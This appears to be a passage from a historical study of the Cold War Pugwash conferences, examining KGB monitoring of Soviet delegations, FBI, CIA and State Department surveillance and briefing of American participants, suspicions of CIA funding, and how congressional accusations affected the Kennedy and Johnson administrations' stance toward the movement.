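A secretary could expect to see papers and correspondence, and to know which scientists had accepted or declined invitations. The organizers called the conferences "private but not secret", and both participants and heads of state, including Khrushchev, received the proceedings. Pavlichenko might have seen drafts and letters that his government would not otherwise have received, but he did not need his position to obtain the finished papers.

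It is unclear whether the Western members understood who Pavlichenko was. Sachse writes that the Americans were not afraid of their Soviet colleagues or the KGB observers, but feared accusations of communist sympathy at home. That suggests they took some Soviet surveillance for granted, but it does not establish that each of them knew about Pavlichenko when they chose him. If they did know, they apparently thought Eaton was the greater danger to Pugwash.

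Pavlichenko also attended the committee's crisis meeting in London on 10 September 1960. Rotblat had been forced to postpone the Moscow conference because several American scientists had withdrawn during the presidential election campaign. Topchiev came with only Pavlichenko. Jerome Wiesner came from the United States in place of Eugene Rabinowitch to explain what had happened.

Wiesner told them that American scientists were in a "politically embarrassing situation" and might be attacked at home if they went to Moscow. He wanted Linus Pauling to stay away from the conference because of Pauling's dispute with the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee. The Americans had been trying for two years to win their government's support for Pugwash, which now seemed possible. Wiesner was likely to become the president's science adviser if John F. Kennedy won.

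Any embassy or intelligence service would have wanted to report this, but none of it was secret. Wiesner was explaining the American position so that the Soviet side would understand it. Topchiev and Pavlichenko concluded, according to Sachse, that they had to accept the Americans' conditions to reach decision-makers in Washington. If Pavlichenko reported the discussion accurately, he was passing on a message that the Americans wanted Moscow to receive.

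### Recruits and secrets

Pavlichenko's presence is not evidence that he cultivated foreigners. To show that, a historian would need to find that the KGB had picked out a participant, built a relationship with him and received help he would not have given an ordinary colleague. Showing that the KGB collected secrets would require identifying restricted information that reached Moscow through a conference. Lüscher and Sachse describe no case of either.

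In May 1958 Eaton complained to Rotblat that the House Committee on Un-American Activities, the FBI and the CIA were spreading false information about foreign members of Pugwash, and especially that they were accusing the Austrian physicist Hans Thirring of being a Soviet agent. Eaton was in a public quarrel with the House committee and had no way of knowing what was in intelligence files, so his denial does not settle the matter. But Sachse, who reports the complaint, offers nothing to support the accusation.

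The Soviet government openly cultivated Eaton. Khrushchev met him repeatedly, and in July 1960 Skobel'tsyn flew from Moscow to Nova Scotia to speak at the ceremony where Eaton received the Lenin Peace Prize. About 5,000 people attended. A government can use such attention to make a friend more useful, but it would hardly publicize a secret agent this way.

During the same years, the US government was building a huge camouflaged nuclear bunker under the Greenbrier, a West Virginia hotel owned by Eaton's railway. The government finished it in 1961, and the public learned of it about thirty years later. Sachse takes the bunker as a sign that Washington trusted Eaton. She does not say whether he knew about it, and officials may have chosen the site more for its location than for its owner. Still, they would probably have gone elsewhere if they had believed he was working for Soviet intelligence.

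The organizers wanted participants who knew about military policy. In May 1959 Rabinowitch told Rotblat that he would like Anthony Buzzard, a retired rear admiral who had been Britain's director of naval intelligence, to take part. He also suggested Amrom Katz of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, and Frederick Seitz, NATO's scientific adviser. Rabinowitch thought private meetings could influence governments only if they included people whom governments trusted.

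That policy made Pugwash more useful for diplomacy and more attractive to an intelligence service. A participant with access to classified work might have said too much over dinner, and the Soviet government could learn a good deal just by comparing what several well-informed Americans thought. No leak is known, but one cannot be ruled out, because Russia has not opened the KGB's records of its foreign operations to historians. Still, the presence of a KGB informant and his contact with people who knew secrets do not by themselves show that Pugwash was an espionage operation.

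### The House Intelligence Committee

A subcommittee of the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence held hearings on Soviet influence operations on 6 and 19 February 1980, published as *Soviet covert action (the forgery offensive)* (1981). As the title indicates, the subcommittee was interested in forged documents, one of the methods that Soviet officials called active measures. According to later accounts, the full committee also received a report that year that Soviet delegates were using Pugwash to promote Soviet propaganda.

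The full committee returned to the subject on 13 and 14 July 1982. John McMahon, the deputy director of central intelligence, and Edward O'Malley of the FBI testified. On the second day the committee heard from Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB officer who had worked in Tokyo under cover as a journalist and defected in 1979. His statement is part of the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Soviet Active Measures* (1982). Levchenko had cultivated Japanese contacts who could influence opinion or policy, which is different work from monitoring a Soviet delegation.

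Intelligence officers could take part in active measures without stealing secrets. The Heritage Foundation's *Unmasking Moscow's "Institute of the U.S.A."* describes how the party's International Department planned and carried out active measures with the KGB and the GRU, Soviet military intelligence. The department also supervised front organizations and kept up contacts with politicians abroad. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, was arguing against Soviet institutions that dealt with Americans, but it cited the 1980 hearings among its sources.

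The 1980 report makes the propaganda charge, not the intelligence one, even though intelligence agencies dealt with the subject. It accused Soviet delegates of promoting a message, which could be true even if no one had given them classified information. If the KGB helped to shape that message, the delegates were taking part in an active measure, but listening to them did not make a Western scientist a source or an agent.

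In a 1998 lecture, Rotblat defended the organization he had run for many years against this kind of criticism. He said that a few Soviet participants had obviously come to push the party line, but that most were genuine scientists who behaved as such. His answer is plausible, but the two groups were not as separate as he suggested. Topchiev, for example, was a real chemist who also carried twelve pages of directives and travelled with Pavlichenko.

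### How technology could leave with a visitor

Pugwash participants met for a few days to discuss policy, while scholars on the official exchanges could spend months in a university department or laboratory. There they could use the equipment, talk to the staff every day and learn methods that nobody had written down.

Published research often leaves out what a competitor most needs. An article may explain how a new material behaves but not how to make it reliably. A visiting scientist who has made it several times beside an experienced colleague can take that skill home without copying a document or breaking a law. If his home institute works for the armed forces, the skill may then help produce a weapon.

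The Soviet side also tended to nominate senior specialists in applied fields such as engineering, while the Americans sent more young scholars, many of whom wanted to study Russian history, literature or society. An engineer who had spent years on a problem could recognize a useful technique much faster than a student could. An American who spent the year in a Soviet archive might gather material for a good book, but he was unlikely to learn anything of military use.

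Critics saw this imbalance as evidence that Moscow used the exchanges to collect technology. Moscow probably did want technology, but this did not require the visitors to be spies, since a government that was behind in a field had an obvious reason to send its best people in that field abroad to learn. The Americans wanted to understand a closed society and had few other ways to live in it. The American government could turn down a Soviet nominee or limit what he saw, so the Soviet Academy did not decide on its own who would work where.

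Members of Congress who wanted to restrict the exchanges sometimes gave reasons other than loss of technology. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Helsinki Forum and East-West Scientific Exchange* (1980) records a hearing on 31 January that year, soon after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan and the Soviet government exiled Andrei Sakharov to Gorky. Two days earlier, Representatives George Brown and Harold Hollenbeck had introduced a resolution calling for a one-year halt to official and nonessential travel by Soviet scientists to the United States. It also recommended that American scientists postpone such trips to the Soviet Union.

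In his opening statement, Brown condemned the invasion and Sakharov's exile, while Hollenbeck focused on Sakharov and the human rights of scientists. Neither mentioned espionage or stolen technology. Brown said the decision not to travel should be left to individual conscience, because the government should not interfere with scientific communication as the Soviet Union had. He also warned against cutting off the other Eastern European countries.

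They did object to unequal exchange, but unlike the critics who worried about engineers, they meant the inequality between scientists who could speak freely and scientists whose government could imprison them for it. In a letter of 25 January to the Soviet procurator general, they and six colleagues asked for the release of the imprisoned scientists Yuri Orlov and Sergei Kovalev, as well as Anatoly Shcharansky and Sakharov. The signatories argued that scientific communication was beneficial "only if it involves exchange between equals".

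### How much did the exchanges leak?

The CIA's 1982 paper *Soviet Acquisition of Western Technology* described exchanges as one of several ways the Soviet government obtained Western technology. The government also bought goods legally, obtained others through illegal trade, used spies and read Western scientific publications. According to the paper, the Soviet intelligence services and their East European allies played the leading part in acquiring technology of military importance.

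An updated paper in 1985 explained how the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw the arms industry, gathered requests from weapons designers and passed them to organizations that could fill them. The KGB and the GRU were the most important of these organizations, but the Academy of Sciences was also one of them. The Academy's role is a stronger argument for caution than anything known about Pugwash, because the Academy chose the Soviet participants in the scientific exchanges. A scientist could be sincere about his research and still return to an employer that had a list of what the arms industry wanted.

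In 1982 the National Academy of Sciences asked a panel led by Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University, to find out how much of the technology loss came through open science. The panel received classified briefings from the intelligence agencies and evidence from universities. Its report, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, accepted that the Soviet Union was acquiring a great deal of Western technology and that some of it was militarily important. It concluded that only a very small part of the loss had come through open scientific communication, including the work of universities.

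The National Academy had a stake in the question, since it ran one of the exchange programs and its members depended on open research. But the finding agreed with the intelligence agencies' emphasis on espionage and trade. It also fits how weapons programs use technology, because a finished machine or a set of production drawings is usually more immediately useful to a factory than a conversation about basic physics.

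Even a small share could include something serious. The intelligence agencies could count only the losses they had discovered, and a smuggled computer is much easier to trace than an idea a visitor picked up in a laboratory. The panel worried more about long visits with hands-on work than about lectures or publications. It proposed limited controls for a few areas of research that were close to military use, moved quickly from the laboratory to production and were not available to Moscow from other countries. It recommended that all other university research be open or, if the danger was great enough, classified.

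In September 1985, the Reagan administration settled on a simpler rule with National Security Decision Directive 189. The directive defined fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, as distinct from industrial development, design and production. These results were to remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security required controls on federally funded fundamental research at universities and laboratories, the government was to use classification, unless a statute provided otherwise. An agency that wanted to keep such research from Soviet scientists would therefore normally have to classify it, which would also keep it from most American scientists.

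## How did the FBI, the CIA and the State Department treat American participants?

American agencies treated scientists who met foreign colleagues as both security risks and sources of information. The FBI kept files on many of them and collected reports from people who attended their meetings. The State Department could refuse a passport to an American or a visa to a foreign guest, but it also briefed American Pugwash delegates and read their reports. The CIA questioned scientists when they came home from abroad. By 1967, the leaders of the American Pugwash group worried more about looking like instruments of the CIA than of Moscow.

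### What the FBI collected

In much of the surveillance, someone simply went to a meeting and reported who was there and what they said. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Early FAS and the FBI* describes the Bureau's files on the Federation from its first years, which historians obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Censors removed the names of those who reported on it, so they may have been members or outsiders sent to collect names. The work must have been easy, since the Federation kept nothing secret.

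The commander of a naval research office in San Francisco also sent a reluctant Navy scientist to join the local chapter and find out what he could. Admiral Inglis, the head of naval intelligence, later wrote to calm FBI director J. Edgar Hoover, addressing him as "My dear Mr. Hoover." Hoover had apparently objected to the Navy doing the FBI's job, though the file does not contain a complaint from him.

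Some of the reports dealt only with opinions. An informer wrote that a group of scientists at the National Bureau of Standards involved in the Federation's public education work thought alike and often made remarks "on the fringe of pinkishness". Officials had a better reason to worry about a Federation questionnaire that asked scientists about their problems with security clearances and how much classified work they did. Many thought the second question broke the security laws, because the answers would show who was doing secret work.

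Willard Libby, a chemist on the Atomic Energy Commission, noticed that the Federation's newsletter opposed the government on several atomic questions. He asked whether the attorney general had ever considered putting the Federation on his list of subversive organizations. While preparing an answer, the FBI noted that its investigation had not found that communists controlled the Federation or that the Federation's policies favoured them. This is strong evidence in the Federation's favour, because the FBI had no reason to be lenient. But the Bureau had still built up a record of people who had only attended a lawful meeting.

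The FBI also kept files on individuals. The Black Vault's *FBI Files* (2026), an online archive of released documents, lists a 355-page release on Robert Bacher, a physicist who had led a division of the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. A scientist who needed access to secret work would have had a file, and these files combine background checks with letters and investigative reports, so a long one does not mean that the FBI suspected its subject of anything.

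Leo Szilard had worked on the bomb and later corresponded with Khrushchev. According to JF Ptak Science Books (2009), a bookseller's blog, the FBI asked Albert Einstein about him and received an excellent recommendation. In the 1990s a former senior KGB officer claimed in a book that Szilard, J. Robert Oppenheimer, Niels Bohr and Enrico Fermi had knowingly passed information to Soviet intelligence after the war. The FBI reviewed its records and cleared all four in May 1995, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI Clears Top Physicists of Passing A-Bomb Secrets* (1995). Szilard had gone further than almost any other American in private dealings with Soviet leaders, so his clearance counts against the idea that such contacts were a cover for spying. But the records were still classified, so outsiders could not check what they contained.

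The released files only partly show what the agencies did. *The G-Men and the H-Bomb*, an article about the FBI's intimidation of atomic scientists in the McCarthy years, says that the Bureau had not released most of the relevant documents and had heavily censored many of the others. Physics Today's *The FBI file of John Wheeler* says that the FBI is one of the easier agencies to get files from, and that a small file may take only six months. The Bureau has also destroyed some records, including one in April 1998 that may have concerned Vannevar Bush, the head of American military research in the Second World War. Rubinson based his history of the American Pugwash group on scientists' letters and presidential and diplomatic papers, which cannot show how closely the FBI watched the delegates.

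In the 1970s a Senate committee found that the CIA had also spent about twenty years photographing envelopes and opening letters that passed through New York between the United States and the Soviet Union. An American who wrote to Aleksandr Topchiev by ordinary mail therefore risked having both governments read the letter.

### Jeffries Wyman in Rome

In 1954 an American diplomat got into trouble for meeting scientists, although that was his job. The CIA took charge of scientific intelligence when it began work in 1947, but its first efforts largely failed. According to Distillations' *Spying in Plain Sight* (2020), the State Department sent a few scientists to European capitals as attachés for two years at a time from 1950, but it expected to get most of its information from ordinary American scientists who happened to be travelling.

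Jeffries Wyman, a molecular biologist, was the attaché in Paris. On 20 April 1954, while visiting Rome, he found an urgent message at his hotel telling him to expect a visitor from the legal attaché's office around midnight. The visitor missed his plane, and the next day two men showed Wyman FBI badges at the American embassy. They wanted to know why he had met Oppenheimer and Haakon Chevalier, a suspected Soviet informer, in Paris.

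Wyman answered that he welcomed any American scientist who came to Paris and asked about his local contacts. The FBI cleared him, but he wrote in his official diary that he had "felt for a moment like a criminal". The agents asked about Chevalier because Oppenheimer's friendship with him was an issue in the security hearing then under way in Washington. The government had asked its scientists to talk to foreigners, including communists, but could then investigate them for doing so.

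### Passports and visas

The Internal Security Act of 1950, also called the McCarran Act, barred visas for communists and for any foreigner whose activities might be "prejudicial to the public interest". By some estimates it kept out half of the foreign scientists who wanted to visit. Joseph Koepfli, a chemist, was the State Department's first science adviser. His office spent more than a hundred hours clearing a single scientist under the act, and one of his seven staff members worked only on visas.

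Koepfli persuaded his superiors to use an exception in an older immigration law that allowed temporary visas for otherwise inadmissible people. This made him enemies, and in December 1953 *U.S. News and World Report* quoted an unnamed Republican official who called his office a "stink hole of out-and-out Communists". The magazine printed a retraction after Koepfli's lawyers threatened to sue for a million dollars, but he soon returned to the California Institute of Technology. The department then cut the office's budget, and the attaché program dwindled.

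Visa problems reached Pugwash in 1958. Michel Magat, a French scientist, had been invited to speak at a radiation conference in Burlington, Vermont, and to the chemical companies Dow and DuPont. In July he told Eugene Rabinowitch, the chief American organizer, that American officials had held up his visa until it was too late to travel. He suspected that the delay was connected to 1952, when they had refused him a visa because of what he called his "pacifist activities". That two large American companies had invited him suggests he was not an obvious danger.

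Magat asked Rabinowitch whether it would be "proper" to hold international conferences in the United States if specialists like him might be unable to come. Pugwash met in Vermont in 1961 but did not return to the United States until 1970. Rubinson takes Magat's case as a sign of how much the choice of site mattered, although he does not show that visas explain the nine-year gap. Soviet visitors also faced restrictions within the country. When some of them could not get permission to travel beyond the United Nations in New York, Cyrus Eaton, the early patron of Pugwash, gave dinners for them in the city.

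The State Department could also keep Americans at home by refusing them passports. In 1952 it refused one to Linus Pauling, who wanted to attend a scientific meeting in London, though it let him go to Stockholm two years later to collect his Nobel Prize in chemistry. In June 1958, between the second and third Pugwash conferences, the Supreme Court ruled in Kent v. Dulles that Congress had not authorized the secretary of state to refuse passports because of a person's beliefs or associations. After that, the department had much less control over which Americans went to Pugwash, while the Soviet party leadership continued to approve every Soviet delegate.

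### Pauling and Eaton before the committees

Congress could still make participation unpleasant. Pauling testified twice in 1960 before the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee about the petition against nuclear testing that he had filed with the United Nations in January 1958. On 17 March 1961 the subcommittee accused him of "consistent pro-Soviet bias", according to *Pro-Soviet Bias* (1961), a Reuters report in the New Zealand newspaper the *Press*. The senators alleged that communists had exploited the petition as part of a fraudulent Soviet peace offensive. The subcommittee's staff made the same kind of argument against Pugwash two months later. Even if communists did exploit the petition, they need not have written it, and Pauling could have opposed testing for his own reasons.

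Eaton deliberately provoked the FBI in May 1958, when he told the television interviewer Mike Wallace that it and other agencies were engaged in "snooping" and "informing", and compared the country to a police state. He claimed that the American system was more extensive than Hitler's, including the Gestapo. The comparison was absurd, and he was much more indulgent toward the Soviet government, which had a far more powerful secret police. But Sachse found that nearly all the North American newspapers supported his right to say it, including many that disliked his friendship with Khrushchev.

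Francis Walter, who chaired the House Committee on Un-American Activities, announced that he would subpoena Eaton. Eaton looked forward to arguing at the hearing that secrecy and surveillance obstructed science and kept scientists from discussing how to prevent a nuclear war. After waiting a month, he went to Washington and argued with Walter at length in another congressman's office. The subpoena never came, and Sachse suggests that Walter may have realized a hearing would hurt him more than it would hurt Eaton. A university physicist who depended on government contracts or a security clearance could not have taken the same risk as a railway millionaire.

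Eaton complained to Rotblat that the FBI, the CIA and the House committee were monitoring Pugwash participants. His claim is plausible, since the FBI kept files on other scientists, but Sachse cites no agency document that confirms it.

Another threat was the Logan Act of 1799, which forbids private citizens to deal with foreign governments to defeat U.S. measures. Critics accused Eaton of breaking it when he met Khrushchev in Moscow in September 1958. Senator Thomas Dodd, who later led the attack on Pugwash, threatened him with it again during his 1960 tour of Eastern Europe. Eaton rebuked Dodd from the lectern while accepting an honorary doctorate in Prague.

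In 1955 the State Department asked Eaton to receive two Soviet delegations, one of farm officials and one of journalists. The visits for which his critics attacked him had thus begun at Washington's request. This is better evidence of official trust than the passport Sachse cites. Sachse argues that Eaton could not have received it without the department's consent and so could count on its trust, but after Kent v. Dulles the department might have been unable to refuse him.

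### Briefings and debriefings

Distillations reports that the CIA questioned civilian scientists after their trips abroad but failed to get scientific intelligence it could act on. The science attachés did no better, although both efforts had more success in building friendly relations with foreign scientists. A visiting chemist probably saw only what his hosts chose to show him, and he might not have known which details mattered to an intelligence officer. Distillations does not connect the CIA's interviews with Pugwash, so they are not evidence that the agency debriefed Pugwash delegates.

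The State Department's dealings with Pugwash are better documented, partly because British diplomats recorded them. In February 1965 a Foreign Office official noted that the department sent no official representative to the conferences, so that it could more easily "disown the conclusions of a particularly unsatisfactory meeting". But it did "discreetly" brief the American participants. American officials hoped that Pugwash would become more scientific and less political, and had considered cutting off its funds if criticism of the West continued at the meetings.

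This arrangement gave Washington several advantages with few drawbacks. A delegate who had heard the government's view could explain it accurately to Soviet colleagues and bring back their reaction. Jerome Wiesner had reported to the government after the conferences of 1958 and 1960, and Bernard Feld, who chaired the American group, usually sent the conference papers to the State Department. If a conference produced an embarrassing statement, the department could attribute it to private citizens.

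Interest in Washington varied a good deal. In March 1960 Rabinowitch visited President Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, who noted in his diary receiving "a hard sell of the Pugwash conferences". Kistiakowsky told Rabinowitch he was not at all sure of their value.

Before the 1963 conference in Dubrovnik, Yugoslavia, the Foreign Office asked who the American delegates were and whether the Americans planned to plant official views there. The British embassy replied that American officials were "very relaxed" about the conference. The Kennedy administration just hoped that the scientists would avoid disarmament and discuss "non-controversial subjects", such as cooperation on development in poor countries. Rubinson concludes that both governments hoped to turn Pugwash into an anti-communist mouthpiece. The Foreign Office's question supports his conclusion about Britain, but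 the answer from Washington suggests that the Americans were more interested in keeping the topics harmless than in taking over the meeting.

Unlike Soviet delegates, who carried instructions, American participants could ignore the advice the State Department gave in its briefings. The department's complaints after the conferences of 1964, 1965 and 1967 show that it did not control what the participants signed.

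### Donald Brennan's private notes

American participants could collect information too, as Soviet ones could. Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute, a research organization that studied nuclear strategy, attended both Pugwash conferences in England in 1962. In *Personal Notes on the "Pugwash" Conferences on Science & World Affairs* (1963), he reported private conversations that would not appear in the official proceedings. He wrote for a small group of readers and asked them not to reproduce the text.

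Brennan began by assessing new Soviet participants. The physicist Lev Artsimovich impressed him most, and he thought Artsimovich the best at discussing substantive matters. He passed on another Westerner's suggestion that Artsimovich had led the development of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, but warned that it was only a guess.

Brennan then analysed a remark by General Nikolai Talensky, a Soviet military writer, who had told a working group that his country now had many mobile strategic weapons, which are harder for an enemy to find and destroy. Brennan pointed out that Talensky might not know the facts, and might have made the claim so that Americans would report it to readers like Brennan's. He still thought the remark probably showed the direction of Soviet policy. Talensky did not read English but knew American theories about mobile weapons, which meant that somebody in Moscow was translating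 or discussing them.

Over lunch, Talensky said that a friend who commanded a division might use his nuclear weapons without permission if the division were about to be destroyed. Brennan asked whether the weapons could have locks with combinations that only a distant headquarters knew. Talensky did not seem to recognize the idea. Neither did Igor Tamm or Vasily Emelyanov, who had recently headed the Soviet atomic energy committee, when Brennan raised it with them. Artsimovich studied a sketch of the system for half a minute and objected that the headquarters would become an attractive target.

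Brennan cautiously inferred from these reactions that the Soviet Union probably had no such locks. He did not tell Artsimovich whether Western weapons had them, but he gave him the sketch to take home. He had learned something about the control of Soviet nuclear weapons and passed on an idea that could make an accidental war less likely. If a Soviet delegate had written a similar memorandum about American physicists, critics of Pugwash could have cited it as good evidence that the meetings served Soviet intelligence. Yet nobody in Brennan's account gave away a document or was recruited, and Talensky and Artsimovich could decide for themselves what to say.

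The Pentagon used the London conference more directly. In August 1962 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, gave a speech on preventing accidental war and acknowledged that the Soviet Union might honestly believe it needed large forces. Howard Margolis, an official in the defense secretary's office, had copies flown to London, where Brennan and the Harvard economist Wassily Leontief handed them to most of the English-speaking Soviet participants. One of these participants said he could agree with more than half of the speech and promised to circulate it at home.

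The American government was using a private conference to get its message to Moscow, but the Soviet readers knew whose speech it was and could judge it accordingly. At Lac Beauport in 1958, by contrast, Soviet delegates had orders to present their government's settled positions as their own proposals.

### Was Pugwash a CIA instrument?

Official interest in Pugwash raised the opposite suspicion, that the American government was manipulating it. In 1962, when the Continuing Committee was considering starting a journal, its British publicity officer, Wayland Young, asked whether an American publisher would be more open to political pressure than a British one. In 1966 Eaton told the American group that aggressively anti-communist scientists, some with ties to the CIA, were gaining influence at every conference.

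The suspicion became much more plausible in February 1967, when the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had for years secretly financed student, academic, research, labour and other organizations at home and abroad, often by passing money through foundations. The Asia Foundation had presented itself as private since 1951, although the CIA funded and controlled it. Scientists who had accepted foundation money in good faith could no longer be sure where it had come from.

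Feld assured Rabinowitch and Frank Long on 18 February that Pugwash could not have received CIA money even by accident, because the foundations since revealed as fronts had rejected its appeals a few years earlier. He joked that the agency must have considered the group too unreliable or "too ineffectual" to be worth paying. His evidence was sound for the foundations he knew about, but he could not have known whether the press had identified every front.

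Rabinowitch was less certain. He thought the American group might once have received $3,500 from the Kaplan Fund, which had channeled CIA money, though perhaps not yet at the time of the grant. If his memory was correct, Feld's denial was too confident. But $3,500 would not have bought control of Pugwash, especially if the recipients did not know where it came from. Rabinowitch knew of no CIA attempt to influence the conferences. He blamed Congress for the scandal, because it would not pay openly for cultural work abroad but gave almost unlimited funds to the military and the CIA.

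Pauling made a much larger accusation, that Pugwash had received $100,000 from the CIA in 1961. Rubinson says Pauling had no evidence. The figure also fits poorly with the finances of the American group, which ran on about $25,000 in most years of the 1960s. In September 1962 it had $35,805, including $5,000 from the Danforth Foundation, $2,500 from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and $1,200 from Eaton. These accounts do not cover 1961, but a group that had just received $100,000 would probably not have been so short of money a year or two later.

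The Americans also guarded against infiltration. Alexander Rich, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reminded Feld in March 1967 that they had once turned down a participant who was reportedly living entirely on CIA money. Later that month Feld promised Rotblat to keep the list of American participants "clean" in view of their "narrow escape from CIA infiltration". This is hard to reconcile with his earlier assurance that there was nothing to worry about. In 1968 Jeremy Stone, an arms control specialist, wrote to Feld to deny a rumour that he worked for the agency, and Feld replied that he had never doubted him.

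Some of the pressure on Pugwash was open and unrelated to the CIA. Rabinowitch recalled that after the 1960 Moscow conference, the Ford Foundation wanted the American leaders, mainly him, replaced by more "reliable" people such as Paul Doty before it would fund the next conference. The leaders stayed, and Ford funded the conference anyway. Rabinowitch also said that Frederick Seitz and Harrison Brown, senior figures in both Pugwash and the National Academy of Sciences, wanted "some influence on the political behavior" of the American participants. He did not expect the Academy to succeed in keeping out opponents of the Vietnam War.

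The American Pugwash group took advice from officials and money from foundations that officials could influence, but it also defied the State Department on Vietnam and on NATO's nuclear plans. Its dealings with the government did not amount to secret direction that would have made Pugwash an American front.

In 1967, Feld was mainly concerned about openly provided funding. The Ford Foundation had begun to support the group substantially two years earlier, at one point with about $20,000 a year, and he expected to need more from Ford, the National Academy and the government. The State Department's support wavered, he wrote, and might waver more often if the group's finances depended on the department's goodwill. He welcomed the department's suggestions but said he would be "vastly disturbed" if officials began to use Pugwash as a front for government policy. He was writing from Paris, and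 admitted that some of his "paranoid" thoughts might have come from "constant exposure to French Americophobia".

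## What did the accusations do to the dialogues?

The accusations delayed one Pugwash conference, helped push out the movement's first patron, and probably made some officials and foundations wary of it. The meetings continued despite them, and the American participants kept their access to the White House under Kennedy. Lyndon Johnson, who succeeded Kennedy in November 1963, kept Pugwash at a greater distance. He had several reasons, probably including fear of charges like Senator Dodd's.

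### Scientists who stayed away

Some American scientists disliked the idea of Pugwash before any senator attacked it. Of the 66 members of the National Academy of Sciences who replied to Rabinowitch's survey, 13 opposed the meetings. Paul Rubinson, in his chapter in Kraft and Sachse, dates the survey to 1959, but the letter he cites for it is from 14 January 1958, more than three years before the Senate staff published their analysis. The opponents distrusted Soviet intentions, but they also doubted that scientists were fit to discuss nuclear disarmament, an objection that did not depend on suspicion of Moscow. Rubinson does not say how many members failed to reply, so we cannot tell from the survey how common opposition was in the whole Academy.

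Rotblat had a similar problem with a much larger survey. According to Sachse, the organizers sent questionnaires to 35,000 scientists, but only 20 percent of those in Western countries answered. When Rotblat then asked British scientists why they had not replied, 90 percent responded. He concluded that 48 percent of British scientists favoured Pugwash, 27 percent opposed it and 25 percent were indifferent.

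The most common excuse, given by 18 percent, was a lost questionnaire. Another 17.5 percent did not want to be involved in anything political, 7.5 percent disagreed with "the Pugwash ideas", and 2 percent disapproved of the committee members' views. Rubinson suspects that many of these scientists found Pugwash too left-wing. The figures support this only to a limited extent, since a scientist who avoided politics might have avoided a conservative group too, and very few people objected to the committee members themselves.

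In 1960 the fear of political attack disrupted a conference. Rotblat had planned the Moscow meeting for April but moved it to September, partly because too few Americans with good government connections had accepted. Over the summer, as the presidential campaign grew more bitter, several of those who had accepted withdrew, and he had to postpone it again until after the election. At a crisis meeting in London, the committee discussed moving the conference to Vienna or bringing forward one in the United States. Topchiev tried to reassure the Americans by saying that the Soviet Union held Pugwash in the highest regard. Sachse writes that this made them more anxious, because their critics held Soviet approval against them.

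Sachse suggests that if the conference had met in April, the scientists might have helped settle technical disagreements about a test ban before the leaders of the four nuclear powers met in Paris in May. But the summit collapsed over the American U-2 spy flight, and the scientists could hardly have prevented that collapse. The delay probably did more harm to goodwill toward Pugwash than to the test ban negotiations.

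### The Kennedy years

The staff analysis of May 1961 came too late to turn the new administration against Pugwash. Jerome Wiesner was already Kennedy's science adviser. He and Walt Rostow, another of the president's advisers, had both attended the Moscow conference, so they knew firsthand what happened at the meetings. Carl Kaysen, a former Kennedy official, told Rubinson that Wiesner "was a driving force to do something about the test ban negotiations".

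Pugwash also attracted more scientists with government experience after the staff analysis appeared. Sachse names Hans Bethe, Isidor Rabi, Frank Long and George Kistiakowsky among the advisers who went to the conferences in Vermont in 1961 and in Cambridge and London in 1962. Kistiakowsky had doubted the value of Pugwash when he worked for Eisenhower. As late as 1959, the British government was unsure whether the conferences were just "communist front gatherings", but it then asked Sir John Cockcroft of the Atomic Energy Authority to assemble a strong and politically reliable team for Moscow.

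Rubinson thinks American Pugwash scientists had their greatest political influence of the Cold War around the time of the Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963, so the staff had not kept them away from policy, if that was the hope.

Conservative senators revived the charges during that year's hearings on the treaty. In the Armed Services Committee's Preparedness Investigating Subcommittee, they said Soviet scientists had lied to Wiesner in Moscow in 1960 and had been "planning [nuclear tests] all the time". The Soviet Union had resumed testing in September 1961, which made the accusation plausible. But a Soviet physicist at a Pugwash conference might not have known what his government intended, and the government might not yet have decided whether to test.

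In the Foreign Relations Committee, senators and witnesses listed treaties that Moscow had broken. Secretary of State Dean Rusk answered that the test ban treaty was "not standing upon the foundation of trust". Rubinson sees the hearings as a defeat for the Pugwash ideal of objective discussion between scientists who could rise above national loyalties. However, Pugwash scientists had spent years on methods of inspection because they knew that neither government would take the other's word. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which the United States could detect for itself, but did not ban underground tests. The Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19.

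### Johnson's refusal

President Kennedy had sent greetings to Pugwash conferences, and President Johnson sent one to a meeting in India in January 1964. On 13 September Wiesner and Paul Doty cabled from the conference in Karlovy Vary, Czechoslovakia, to ask for another. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, refused, saying Pugwash would survive without the "banality" of a "repeated official blessing from on high".

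In a handwritten note to Bundy, a State Department official was more candid, warning that a greeting might hurt the president in an election year "because of congressional criticisms of Pugwashery". The note is the best evidence that the accusations changed a decision in the White House. The department's complaints about the Karlovy Vary press release cannot explain the refusal, because they came later, in December.

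Rubinson doubts that Johnson had much to fear. Rubinson found no comments on Pugwash in the *Congressional Record* for 1963 or 1964, and Johnson won the election by a landslide. But committees print their hearings separately, so a search of the *Record* would miss what senators had said about Wiesner the year before. Nobody in September could be sure how the election would turn out, and the Internal Security Subcommittee was about to produce its second staff analysis of Pugwash. If the official knew about the analysis, he had good reason to expect more criticism.

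Johnson knew Dodd well. As Senate majority leader in 1959, he had welcomed the new senator, won his support in a dispute over the filibuster and helped him get a leading position on the subcommittee. He also remembered how opponents had attacked President Truman after the communists won China's civil war in 1949. In 1965 a China specialist at the State Department warned Bundy of the likely reaction at home if the United States failed to resist communism in South Vietnam, and mentioned Dodd by name. That year Johnson said he would be "destroyed" if Dodd accused him of being soft on communism.

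These remarks show that Johnson took Dodd seriously. But both came after he had refused the greeting, and the specialist was writing about Vietnam. To connect them with Pugwash, Rubinson has to assume that a fear Johnson expressed about the largest foreign policy questions also determined how he handled a routine message to a scientific conference. The note to Bundy makes this assumption reasonable for September 1964, but the note is weaker evidence about the following years, when Johnson no longer had an election to win.

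### Vietnam and unwelcome advice

Pugwash had hoped that the first refusal was an exception. Before the Venice conference of April 1965, Rotblat worried that if Johnson stayed silent again, people would think the American establishment had withdrawn its support. Bernard Feld passed this concern on to Wiesner. Johnson sent no greeting to Venice and refused one for the next conference, in Addis Ababa. Feld complained to the State Department that a message to Addis Ababa would have been "highly appropriate", since the subject was science in developing countries.

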